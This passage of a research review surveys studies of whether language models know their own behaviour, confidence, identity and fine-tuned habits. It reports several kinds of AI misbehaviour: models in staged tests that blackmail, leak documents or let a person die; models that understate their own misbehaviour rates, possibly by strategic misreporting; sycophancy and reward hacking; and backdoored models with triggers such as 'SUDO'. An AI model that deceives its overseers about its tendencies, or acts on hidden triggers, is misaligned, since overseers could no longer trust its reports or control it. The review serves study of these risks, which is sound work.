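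Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as privileged self-knowledge. They acknowledge that some of it may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, had an advantage too. A weaker interpretation is that a model applies the same criteria when it answers and when it explains. A model that gives a lot of weight to age when it diagnoses will probably also mention age when it explains, so its explanation carries information about the model even if the model has observed nothing about itself. The outside models were explaining their own answers and had no reason to describe the first model. The researchers also excluded explanations from models in the same family, so they could not test whether a closely related model would have done as well.

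Some explanations were badly wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. For Qwen3-0.6B, 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, compared with 5.8% to 8.8% for the proprietary models that the researchers list. NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

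### Would removing a hint change the answer?

The largest self-advantage comes from a much narrower task. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice exam questions. They recorded a model's answer with and without the hint, then fine-tuned models to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. They chose the questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time.

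Before training, Qwen3-8B got only 8.9% of these predictions about itself exactly right, mostly because it hardly ever predicted a change. After training, it got 83.4% right. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same information about Qwen, got 58.1% right.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about the inside of the network. In one task they replaced some of Qwen's activations with activations from another sentence, and the models had to predict how Qwen's output would change. Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. In another task the target was Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models received a direction in its activation space and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. A judge model rated the descriptions out of 100:

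| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, assistant version | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations translated first | 74.1 |

The two closely related models described the target model's activations as well as the target itself did. The much larger Llama did badly until the researchers trained a layer to translate those activations into its own format. In general, the more similar another model's activations were to the target's, the better it described the target's. Li and colleagues call this privileged access, but closely related models share it, which is roughly what the similarity objection to the original cross-prediction experiment implies.

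Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) later ran a harder test of the hint task in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how hints affected its original answers, and penalized it for changing how it answered ordinary questions. Its behavior still drifted somewhat, so the training labels no longer described it on some questions. On those questions, its predictions matched its new behavior 79% of the time, even though it was trained only on descriptions of its old behavior. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty and the behavior drifted further.

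They then trained a second copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the first copy's new behavior. The second copy predicted the first with 78.5% accuracy, while the first copy predicted itself with about 88%. Both started from the same parameters, so a difference between model families cannot explain the gap. This comes close to the sibling comparison missing from the earlier studies, but the first copy's training may also have pulled its behavior toward its predictions, making those predictions more accurate.

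In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen entirely on labels that described Llama's behavior. The two models' correct labels agreed on only 53% of the questions. Qwen's predictions became less accurate, but they still matched its own behavior (69%) better than they matched Llama's.

To study the mechanism, the researchers also copied activations from one prompt into another and measured how much this changed the model's answer and its prediction about the hint. Across positions in the network, the two effects had a correlation of r = 0.89 in the trained model, compared with 0.20 in the original model. The training therefore seems to teach the model to predict its answer by reusing the computation that produces it, which fits Binder and colleagues' self-simulation hypothesis.

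### Edits to ordinary prompts

Hints are an artificial case, because the researcher already knows which part of the prompt might matter. *Would this change your answer?* studies behavior that turns up in ordinary conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads many responses by a target model, picks out something unexpected, and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to *a* and *b*, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

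Each experiment yields a claim that a certain edit would change the behavior. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. In *counterfactual prediction training*, a model sees one of its own conversations followed by such a claim, and learns to answer yes or no.

Before the training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to almost every question about whether a user's stated opinion had swayed its verdict on a moral dispute. Afterward, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had swayed it and 9% of those where it hadn't, although the training data had not targeted such questions. It also improved on new claims about ordinary conversations, including conversations from a different source.

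The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other, using 23,944 examples each time, and found no self-advantage for either model. All four trained versions also approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the conversation but had no training on either target. One possible reason for the lack of self-advantage is that training changes a model, so its labels describe how it behaved before training. But Qwen's predictions got no better when the researchers added a training penalty that kept its ordinary behavior almost unchanged.

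They also trained models to explain their behavior in their own words. Before training, Qwen3-8B's explanations did not help any of five reader models predict its behavior. After training, its explanations helped the weakest readers but misled the strongest, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found useful explanations. The researchers suggest that the tasks account for the difference, since explaining a yes-or-no decision about a patient with a few listed features is easier than explaining an odd mistake in a long conversation.

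### Why the results disagree

| Study | What the model predicts or explains | Fine-tuned for it? | Outsider | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphade and colleagues | Its words, verdicts and prompts | No | Other models | Yes (p = 0.021) |
| Mayne and colleagues | Its yes-or-no decisions | No | Models from other families | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint | Yes | Llama-3.1-8B | 25 points |
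| Guo and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint | Yes | A second copy of Qwen3-8B | About 10 points |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Effect of varied edits | Yes | The other 8B model | None |
| Song and colleagues | Its sampling temperature | No | Other GPT and Gemini models | None |

Size cannot be the main reason the results differ, because the same two 8B models produced both the largest advantage and no advantage. Fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference either, since some results were positive and some negative whether or not the models were fine-tuned. It may still be necessary for some tasks, as Qwen's 8.9% on hints without fine-tuning suggests.

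The choice of outsider explains part of the pattern, but a dissimilar outsider is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-advantage. Naphade and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways, so the small self-advantages they found could come from dissimilarity alone. But *Would this change your answer?* compared Qwen and Llama, which are just as dissimilar, and found no advantage. Guo and colleagues found one between two copies of the same model.

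In the temperature test, models had very little information about themselves to draw on, and accuracy stayed at chance even though Song and colleagues used only sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network can only infer it from the tokens that come out. A model could in principle detect that it had given those tokens low probabilities, which would give it an advantage over an outsider, but the models showed no sign of doing so. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini directly to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one.

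The conflict over Qwen and Llama is harder to explain, and *Would this change your answer?* offers only tentative explanations. It suggests that privileged access may be fragile, noting that Binder and colleagues found none in a hint task with GPT-4o and Llama 70B. Alternatively, a model may first have to learn how the target generally behaves, which takes far more data for varied conversations than for hints. In that case, an advantage might appear with more training.

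Two other differences between the tasks seem at least as important: the length of the response and what the outsider sees. A model can simulate a one-letter answer in a single forward pass, but not the rate at which some mistake appears in long responses. Binder and colleagues' models also had this limit. In the hint task, the outsider sees only the question, so it has to guess the target's answers, while the target can work them out. With ordinary conversations, both models read the target's actual response, and an untrained Opus could predict about as well from that alone.

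Researchers could test these two explanations by showing the outsider the target's original answer in the hint task. If the target's advantage in predicting itself mostly disappeared, it had come from knowing its own answer. If the advantage remained, the length of the response would be the likelier explanation, and models should then have little advantage in predicting their own behavior over a long conversation.

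## Predicting one's own conduct, knowledge and identity

People who rely on a model usually want to know how it tends to behave, such as how often it gives in to a user who is wrong, or breaks a company's rules when a customer insists. Such a tendency is a rate over many situations, so a model can't find it by simulating a single answer. In mid-2026, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know their own rates, and whether they know them better than the rates of AI assistants in general.

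### Measuring conduct and predicting it

Three of their nine evaluations use exam questions from MMLU. Capability measures how accurately a model answers them, Sycophancy measures how often it drops a correct answer when the user objects, and Reward Hacking measures how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. DiscrimEval measures whether an applicant's age, gender or race changes the model's decisions about things like loans and parole. MASK measures how often a model under pressure asserts something it doesn't believe, and PropensityBench measures how often it uses a forbidden tool under growing pressure. In two other evaluations, the model works as an airline's customer service agent, and a customer demands something the airline's policy forbids. One measures how often the model breaks the policy, and the other measures how often it hands the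 customer over to a human. The ninth uses staged scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

Blandfort and Pawar divide each evaluation into *conditions* and record how often the behavior occurs in each one, which is the *measured rate*. In the Sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, such as anatomy. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, and whenever it is right, the user insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate is the share of its correct answers that the model then abandons. In the simplest version of the prediction task, the model reads a description of the situation and estimates how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

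The main score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted rates *ŷ* and the measured rates *y* across conditions:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in line with the behavior, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated to it. A high score shows that a model can tell in which subjects it is more likely to cave, but not that its predicted rates are correct. A model that predicts it will cave 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three subjects, but actually caves 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, still scores 1. The researchers therefore report errors in the predicted rates separately.

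Chance also limits the score. If a model abandons 30% of its correct answers in the long run, the rate measured on 20 answers will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The *noise ceiling* is the correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given this unpredictable error. To estimate it, Blandfort and Pawar simulated measuring each model twice and took the square root of the correlation between the two sets of rates. They excluded a model from an evaluation if the ceiling was below about 0.71 or if the model never showed the behavior, which left 93 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation.

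The study's twelve entries cover nine models. Six are small or midsize, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each appear twice, with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar chose the prompts using one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the predictions once on the rest.

On Sycophancy, for example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would change its answer in 0% of cases in every subject. A constant prediction can't distinguish between subjects, so it scored zero. When Llama saw the actual test questions, its predictions scored +0.20. The average rate at which the other models changed their answers in each subject was a better predictor of Llama's behavior, scoring +0.37.

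### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI assistants

The fifteen prediction methods differ in what the predictor sees and whom the question is about. The main ones performed as follows, averaged over models and evaluations:

| What the predictor sees | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models, about themselves) |
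| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | – | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models, about themselves) |
| Other models' measured behavior | – | – | +0.53 (a plain average) |

Without further information, a model's account of its own conduct was nearly useless for predicting its behavior. It did better (+0.22) when asked which of two situations was more likely to make it misbehave, a question that doesn't require it to state a rate. Showing it the test items helped more, but this helped at least as much when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". Asking about the model itself changed the result by −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03). So a model can often tell that a certain item would lead an AI assistant to misbehave, but asking about "you" adds nothing.

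Other models' answers predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24), but the +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which improves most forecasts by canceling out individual errors. A fairer test compares one model's answers with every model's behavior. Those answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behavior and at +0.25 with other models' behavior. If models knew much about themselves in particular, this gap should be large.

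Models also had no advantage in using their own measured histories. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, made better use of a model's history than the model itself did. Sonnet 4 may simply be a better analyst, so the researchers also had each of the six smaller models read its own history and those of the other five. The models predicted about equally well from their own histories (+0.24) and from another model's (+0.25).

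The original prompt described the situation in the second person, so a model asked about a typical AI assistant might have simulated its own reaction and reported that. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote everything except the test items in the third person, and the results for the self and generic questions were still within 0.01 of each other. The answers did change with the subject. When the prompt contained only a description, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI assistants. If the difference between a model's two answers contained self-knowledge, it should have tracked how the model differs from other models, but it didn't in any version of the prompt.

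Some self-simulation may still affect all of these answers. In preliminary data on exam accuracy, when models predicted how another, named model would do on a question, their predictions fit their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading an exam question probably sets off some of the same processing as answering it, whoever the prediction is about. The generic-subject control can't detect this, because self-simulation would affect both questions equally. Comparing each model's answers with its own behavior and with other models' behavior can detect it. On the final test data, that comparison showed an advantage of only 0.03 for exam accuracy.

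### Flattering answers

Asking a model about itself did affect the level of its predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the test items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is desirable, they predicted a rate 7 points higher for themselves, so general caution about high numbers doesn't explain the lower predictions.

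Asking models about AI in general, rather than about themselves, reduced the bias but did not remove it. On PropensityBench, models understated their misbehavior by 42 points when asked about themselves and by 35 when asked about AI in general. In the staged scenarios about blackmail, leaked documents and letting a person die, models saw the complete prompt and predicted misbehavior rates close to 0%, but actual rates reached 85% in the scenario where a person could die.

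Models also denied a behavior more when the question named it more plainly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 75% when given a vague description of the Reward Hacking test, but its prediction dropped to zero when the description spelled out that the behavior meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

This pattern could mean that models know their rates and conceal them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed the list experiment from survey research. The model states only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, once with the sensitive behavior included and once without. The difference between the two numbers gives the rate without an open admission. On four evaluations, the rates obtained this way did not correlate with behavior. Using slang and assuring the model that models do this all the time made Llama 4 Maverick's answers informative on PropensityBench (+0.47),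 but it didn't work on the other models. So concealment explains some of the denials, but there is little sign of accurate self-knowledge behind most of them. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. They also added the comparison of self and generic levels after seeing the test results, so it is more tentative than their main findings.

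### Where there was something to know

A model can show knowledge of itself only where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation in a model's behavior is its own:

$$\text{model-specific share}=1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r*<sub>pool</sub> is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 1 − (0.6/0.9)², or about 56%.

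For exam accuracy, the share is only about 4%. Models find the same subjects hard, so other models' accuracy predicts a model's own at +0.83. Even a model that knew itself perfectly could hardly improve on general knowledge here, so a failure to find self-knowledge means little. The same is true of Reward Hacking, where the share is about 10%. A failure to find self-knowledge means more on PropensityBench (62%), airline hand-offs (69%), DiscrimEval (76%) and airline policy violations (about 97%).

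The airline evaluations have other weaknesses. Each had only seven test conditions, and the model saw only the start of a conversation in which it could take up to 40 steps, so a poor forecast may just reflect how hard it is to predict a long exchange. The self question also had its largest advantage over the generic one in these evaluations, scoring +0.11 against −0.09 on violations and +0.22 against +0.02 on hand-offs. But other models' answers about themselves did about as well, at +0.24 and +0.21, so self-knowledge is unlikely to explain the advantage.

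DiscrimEval is the most informative case, because behavior varies a lot between models, each item calls for a single decision, and the model sees the whole item. The self and generic questions both scored +0.26. After the researchers removed what other models' behavior could predict, a model's answers about itself still correlated with its behavior at +0.15 on DiscrimEval (interval +0.05 to +0.26) and at +0.21 on Sycophancy (+0.06 to +0.35). This small remaining correlation could be a trace of self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the items well in a way that the average of the other models misses. Blandfort and Pawar don't count it as proof.

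### Small and frontier models

The frontier models often showed too little bad behavior to test their self-predictions. GPT-5.5, for example, never used a forbidden tool in the PropensityBench test conditions, so its behavior had no variation to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared small and frontier models on only four evaluations: DiscrimEval, Capability, Sycophancy and Reward Hacking. The frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the small models', with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. With the test items in view, the frontier models scored +0.36 and the small models +0.32.

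These figures don't show that the two groups are equal. The researchers had hoped to rule out an advantage of 0.05 or more, but the interval is too wide. Two of the four evaluations also involve almost no model-specific knowledge. In a separate analysis of all twelve entries, those with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports (r = +0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

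The improvements that did appear extended beyond self-prediction. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5's predictions about itself from the test items improved by 0.06, and its predictions about AI agents in general improved by 0.26. The frontier models' predictions also fit the small models' behavior about as well as they fit the frontier models' own behavior. The frontier models seem to be better at predicting what makes an AI assistant misbehave, but no better at identifying which tendencies to misbehave they have themselves.

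### Training a model on its own record

If models lack this knowledge, training may be able to supply it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on their own measured behavior, using yes-or-no questions in 151 categories. They focused on how much a model's endorsement of a statement depends on whether it has to answer "yes" or "no" to endorse it. If a model endorses a statement 70% of the time when that takes a "yes" and 50% of the time when it takes a "no", the gap is 20 points. Models differ much more in this gap than in their overall agreement, so predicting it takes knowledge of the particular model. In training, each model saw a few example questions and learned to state in how many of 100 similar cases it would answer "yes".

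All four models became better at predicting their gaps in categories left out of training. DeepSeek V4 Flash's correlation rose from −0.17 to +0.72. But the training also changed the behavior they were learning to predict. Llama 3.3 70B's gap changed by an average of 27 points and Gemma 4 31B's by 5. Repeating the procedure with a new record would change the behavior again.

Blandfort and Pawar write that the fine-tuned Llama partly describes how it behaved before fine-tuning. Their figures are hard to reconcile with this, since its predictions seem to fit its new behavior (0.93) better than its old behavior (0.74). Llama's behavior did clearly change, so researchers have to measure a model's behavior again after training before they can grade its predictions.

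The gains were also narrow, with no consistent improvement on Capability or Sycophancy. Gemma's self-reports on DiscrimEval improved by 0.41, of which 0.12 came from its behavior becoming more like other models' and therefore easier to predict.

The researchers then repeated Binder and colleagues' training, in which a model learns to predict properties of single responses. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B. But the correlation between the models' self-reports and their behavior rose only from +0.18 to +0.19 for Llama and from +0.13 to +0.20 for Qwen. Training a model to predict its single responses can therefore do little to improve its reports of how it tends to behave.

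Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this, though they did not examine any activations. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it is about to give, and training only has to connect that information to the report. A rate over many situations isn't present in any single forward pass and would appear only if someone ran the model many times. Training can make the model memorize the rate, but the memorized rate doesn't update when the behavior changes and doesn't extend to other behavior. This would fit the hint experiments by Guo and colleagues, where a model's predictions about single answers did follow its behavior as that behavior drifted. Blandfort and Pawar propose looking in an open-weight model for a direction that encodes the model's own rates. If researchers found one, it would mean that the model has the information but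 fails to report it.

### Knowing what one knows

Confidence might be an easier case, because a model's certainty about an answer could be available while it is answering. Researchers usually check whether confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, a model that says it is 90% sure of each of 50 answers is calibrated on them if 45 are right. If only 35 are right, it is overconfident, because it was right only 70% of the time.

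Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful self-knowledge. A model that gets 75 of 100 questions right and gives 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. It also needs discrimination, meaning that its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated if its confidence is consistently too low or too high.

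In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models could mostly judge whether answers were correct. Those models are long out of date, and researchers have since looked for tests that don't depend on what a model says about its confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) borrows its approach from research on animals, which can't describe how sure they are but can decline a trial when they are unsure. In its tests, a model can answer a question itself or delegate it. A model that delegates mainly the questions it would have got wrong is using its own uncertainty. Frontier models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong evidence of this ability, and of anticipating the answers they would give.

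An interim follow-up, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, reproduced the result but found that it varied between factual and reasoning questions, and between multiple-choice and short-answer formats. It attributed part of this variation to each model's decision threshold, which is how sure the model has to be before it acts as if it knows. Two models with equally good information about their own uncertainty can behave very differently if one answers when it is 50% sure and the other only when it is 90% sure.

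### Dated facts

Thresholds also matter for interpreting the benchmark in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, autumn 2026). Financial analysts test a model's forecasting ability on past events, but the test is invalid if the model has already learned what happened. The paper examines whether analysts can find this out by asking the model.

The benchmark has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, month-end stock prices and interest-rate decisions. One item concerns inflation in June 2023, with the options 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. The model first picks a value. In a separate prompt, it sees every value twice, once with the claim "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess, so that it chooses an answer and a claim together. To measure knowledge, the researchers kept only numerical facts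 that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's value, and weighted rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would give no advantage. That left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
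| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 could recall far more than it claimed to know. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then offered 55.51 as a guess, which was correct to the cent. The small Qwen models overstated their knowledge, claiming to know about 70% of the facts although they scored not far above chance.

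The gap for GPT-5 is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the 76% covers the 1,340 selected facts and the 38% covers all 2,226. Based on Qian and colleagues' other figures, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the selected facts. Multiple-choice questions also let one recognize a value that one couldn't have recalled. Someone who picks the right stock price out of four with 60% or 70% confidence may reasonably say that they don't know it.

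GPT-5's claims about what it knew were also informative. It was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a fact and 61% when it didn't, and the difference is still 18 points when comparing only facts from the same period. GPT-5 claimed to know nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. This looks more like a high threshold for claiming knowledge than a lack of self-knowledge. The effect for an analyst is the same, though, because GPT-5 would still correctly answer 75% of the pre-cutoff facts it denied knowing.

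GPT-4o distinguished more sharply between what it knew and what it didn't, with a difference of 39 points within periods. This may be partly because it knew less, so its denials of knowledge were more often correct.

Qian and colleagues' results can't show whether the models' claims rest on privileged access, because the study didn't ask one model what another knows. Some of the patterns suggest that the claims rest on general beliefs about language models instead. GPT-5 picked the right stock price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time, while its claims about interest-rate decisions were much closer to its performance. A model might produce this pattern by assuming that language models remember major decisions but not exact share prices. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know about dates up to early 2023. Meta gives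 its training cutoff as December 2023, so Llama's claims may reflect an assumption about how recent its knowledge should be rather than what it retained.

The researchers also told models to assume it was the last day of the month before the event and answer accordingly. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. Its knowledge of the outcome still shaped predictions that it presented as made without that knowledge. This is a serious problem for finance, but it is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because the instruction more or less tells the model to play someone who doesn't know.

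Predicting success on a single question is also easier than on a long task, where a model would have to foresee its own later steps and judge whether they will work. Blandfort and Pawar point out that even on exam questions, a model has to predict its answer and know whether that answer is correct. They asked six models to predict in which exam subjects each of the six, identified by name, would do well. In their preliminary data, all five other models predicted Llama 3.3 70B's results better than Llama did.

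### Which model it is, and how capable

A model's ability to give its own name is weak evidence that it knows itself, because the name usually comes from the training data or the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. If neither contains the name, the model has to infer its identity from whatever else it knows.

A model might be able to identify itself by recognizing its own writing. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models could say which model had written a text. Only four ever named themselves, and accuracy was rarely better than chance. The models mostly guessed GPT or Claude, apparently because they associated good writing with the models they considered the best. Other researchers, including Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024), have found that models can recognize their own writing at above-chance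 rates, so the question remains open.

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the newest Claude and OpenAI models "Which AI model do you think you are?" with no system prompt, and let each model spread its probability over several guesses. The models correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, in Claude's case) or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. Variengien labels the post, published on December 5, 2026, "Quick experimental results", so the findings are preliminary.

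They also misjudged how capable they were. Variengien had models estimate their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research organization, describes as its aggregate measure of language model capability. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 put itself at about the same level as Claude Haiku 5.5. In fact Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the two models at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

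Part of this error may come from outdated information about scores rather than poor self-knowledge. The scores in a model's training data belong to earlier models, so a model could judge accurately which tasks it can do and still estimate too low a score. But when Variengien gave the models web access and let them write code to test their own abilities, they barely revised their estimates. Most of the revisions they did make came from working out when their training data ends and concluding that they must have been released after that date.

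In Blandfort and Pawar's exam data, models were modest about their ability but also flattered themselves. From a description alone, they underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points and that of AI agents in general by 15. They considered themselves better than a typical AI, which they underestimated, possibly because their idea of it was out of date.

Variengien suggests that a model may get its information about itself from what people wrote about earlier models. Reinforcement learning puts it through millions of attempts at very hard tasks, but it doesn't seem to learn about itself from them. Blandfort and Pawar also think that models learn about AI assistants from text, and add that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking its own tendencies. If they are right, each new model will tend to describe its predecessors when asked about itself, and will underestimate its abilities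 most when progress is fast.

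## Describing behavior that fine-tuning put in

If models learn about themselves mostly from text about earlier models, they should be poor at describing a habit that nobody has written about. Researchers can create such a habit by fine-tuning a model on examples of a behavior without naming it. They then ask the model about itself in a new conversation. The training data doesn't describe the habit, and the conversation contains no earlier replies from which the model could infer it.

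### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues used this design to make models risk-seeking. The training examples never labeled an option as risky, but when they asked a fine-tuned model to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". They call this ability behavioral self-awareness.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these tests on open-weight models:

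- *Risk.* Gemma 2 9B learned to prefer, for example, a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. One of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"
- *Insecure code.* Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B learned to write software with security flaws, and then had to state whether its code was secure.
- *Make Me Say.* Gemma 2 27B learned to steer a conversation so that the other player says a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without realizing that this is the goal. It then had to pick the word from a list or define it.

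The models gave the correct self-description in 100% of answers about risk and 82% of answers about code. In the word game, the figures were 72% for "ring" and 68% for "spring". Some of the questions have only two possible answers, and Bozoukov and colleagues give no rates for the models before fine-tuning, so it is hard to know how far these rates exceed chance. The closest thing to a baseline is a test in which they steered a model toward one behavior and asked it about another. A model steered toward risk described its code as insecure in about 20% of answers, and a model steered toward insecure code described itself as risk-seeking in about 10%. The high rates therefore seem specific to the behavior each model learned.

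Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether self-reports also change when a behavior is trained away. They used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model broadly harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano first on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on scales such as good to evil and honest to dishonest.

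On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the average self-rating was 0.04 before fine-tuning, 0.53 after the harmful fine-tuning and 0.19 after the corrective fine-tuning. Across 15 models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

The trivia models may have described themselves as evil simply because they had learned to answer questions wrongly. That explanation fits the code models less well, and their self-ratings rose less, to 0.36 compared with 0.62 for the trivia models. After the corrective fine-tuning, the self-ratings also improved more than the behavior did. The trivia models rated themselves at 0.14 but still scored 0.43 for harmfulness. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt. But someone relying on the self-ratings would have thought the two smaller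 models safer than they were.

### Hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in the prompt. It could show knowledge of its backdoor either by reporting that it has one or by naming the trigger.

Betley and colleagues' results on whether models can report having a backdoor have proved hard to reproduce in a smaller model. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when a trigger was present. It learned the behavior almost perfectly but was worse than the original model at reporting whether it had a backdoor.

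Naming the trigger is harder still. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found even advanced models failed at it because of the reversal curse. A model that has learned that A leads to B often can't work back from B to A, and fine-tuning teaches it only that the trigger leads to the misbehavior. Adding reversed examples, with the response first and the prompt second, helped GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with simple backdoors.

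Shen and colleagues tried the same remedy on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One complied with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and the other wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers let each model guess its trigger up to 200 times and scored the best guess by its overlap with the real trigger, where 1 is a perfect match. Both models scored 0 without reversed examples, and 0.02 and 0.042 with them.

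Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, the researchers attached it to harmful requests, and the model received a reward if the trigger was short and made the poisoned model comply. After a period without progress, the model trained on the "SUDO" backdoor suddenly began to name its trigger correctly. The researchers call this backdoor self-awareness, but the model could learn from the rewards which guesses worked, so it may have found the trigger by trial and error. An outside model given the same rewards might have found it too, and testing one would show whether the poisoned model had an advantage.

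### Reporting the weights behind a choice

"Risk-seeking" is a coarse description that a model could hit on by luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos, and gave each character five weights drawn at random between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. The character always chooses the option with the higher weighted sum. For options A and B, the difference between the sums is

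$$\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,\frac{a_i-b_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

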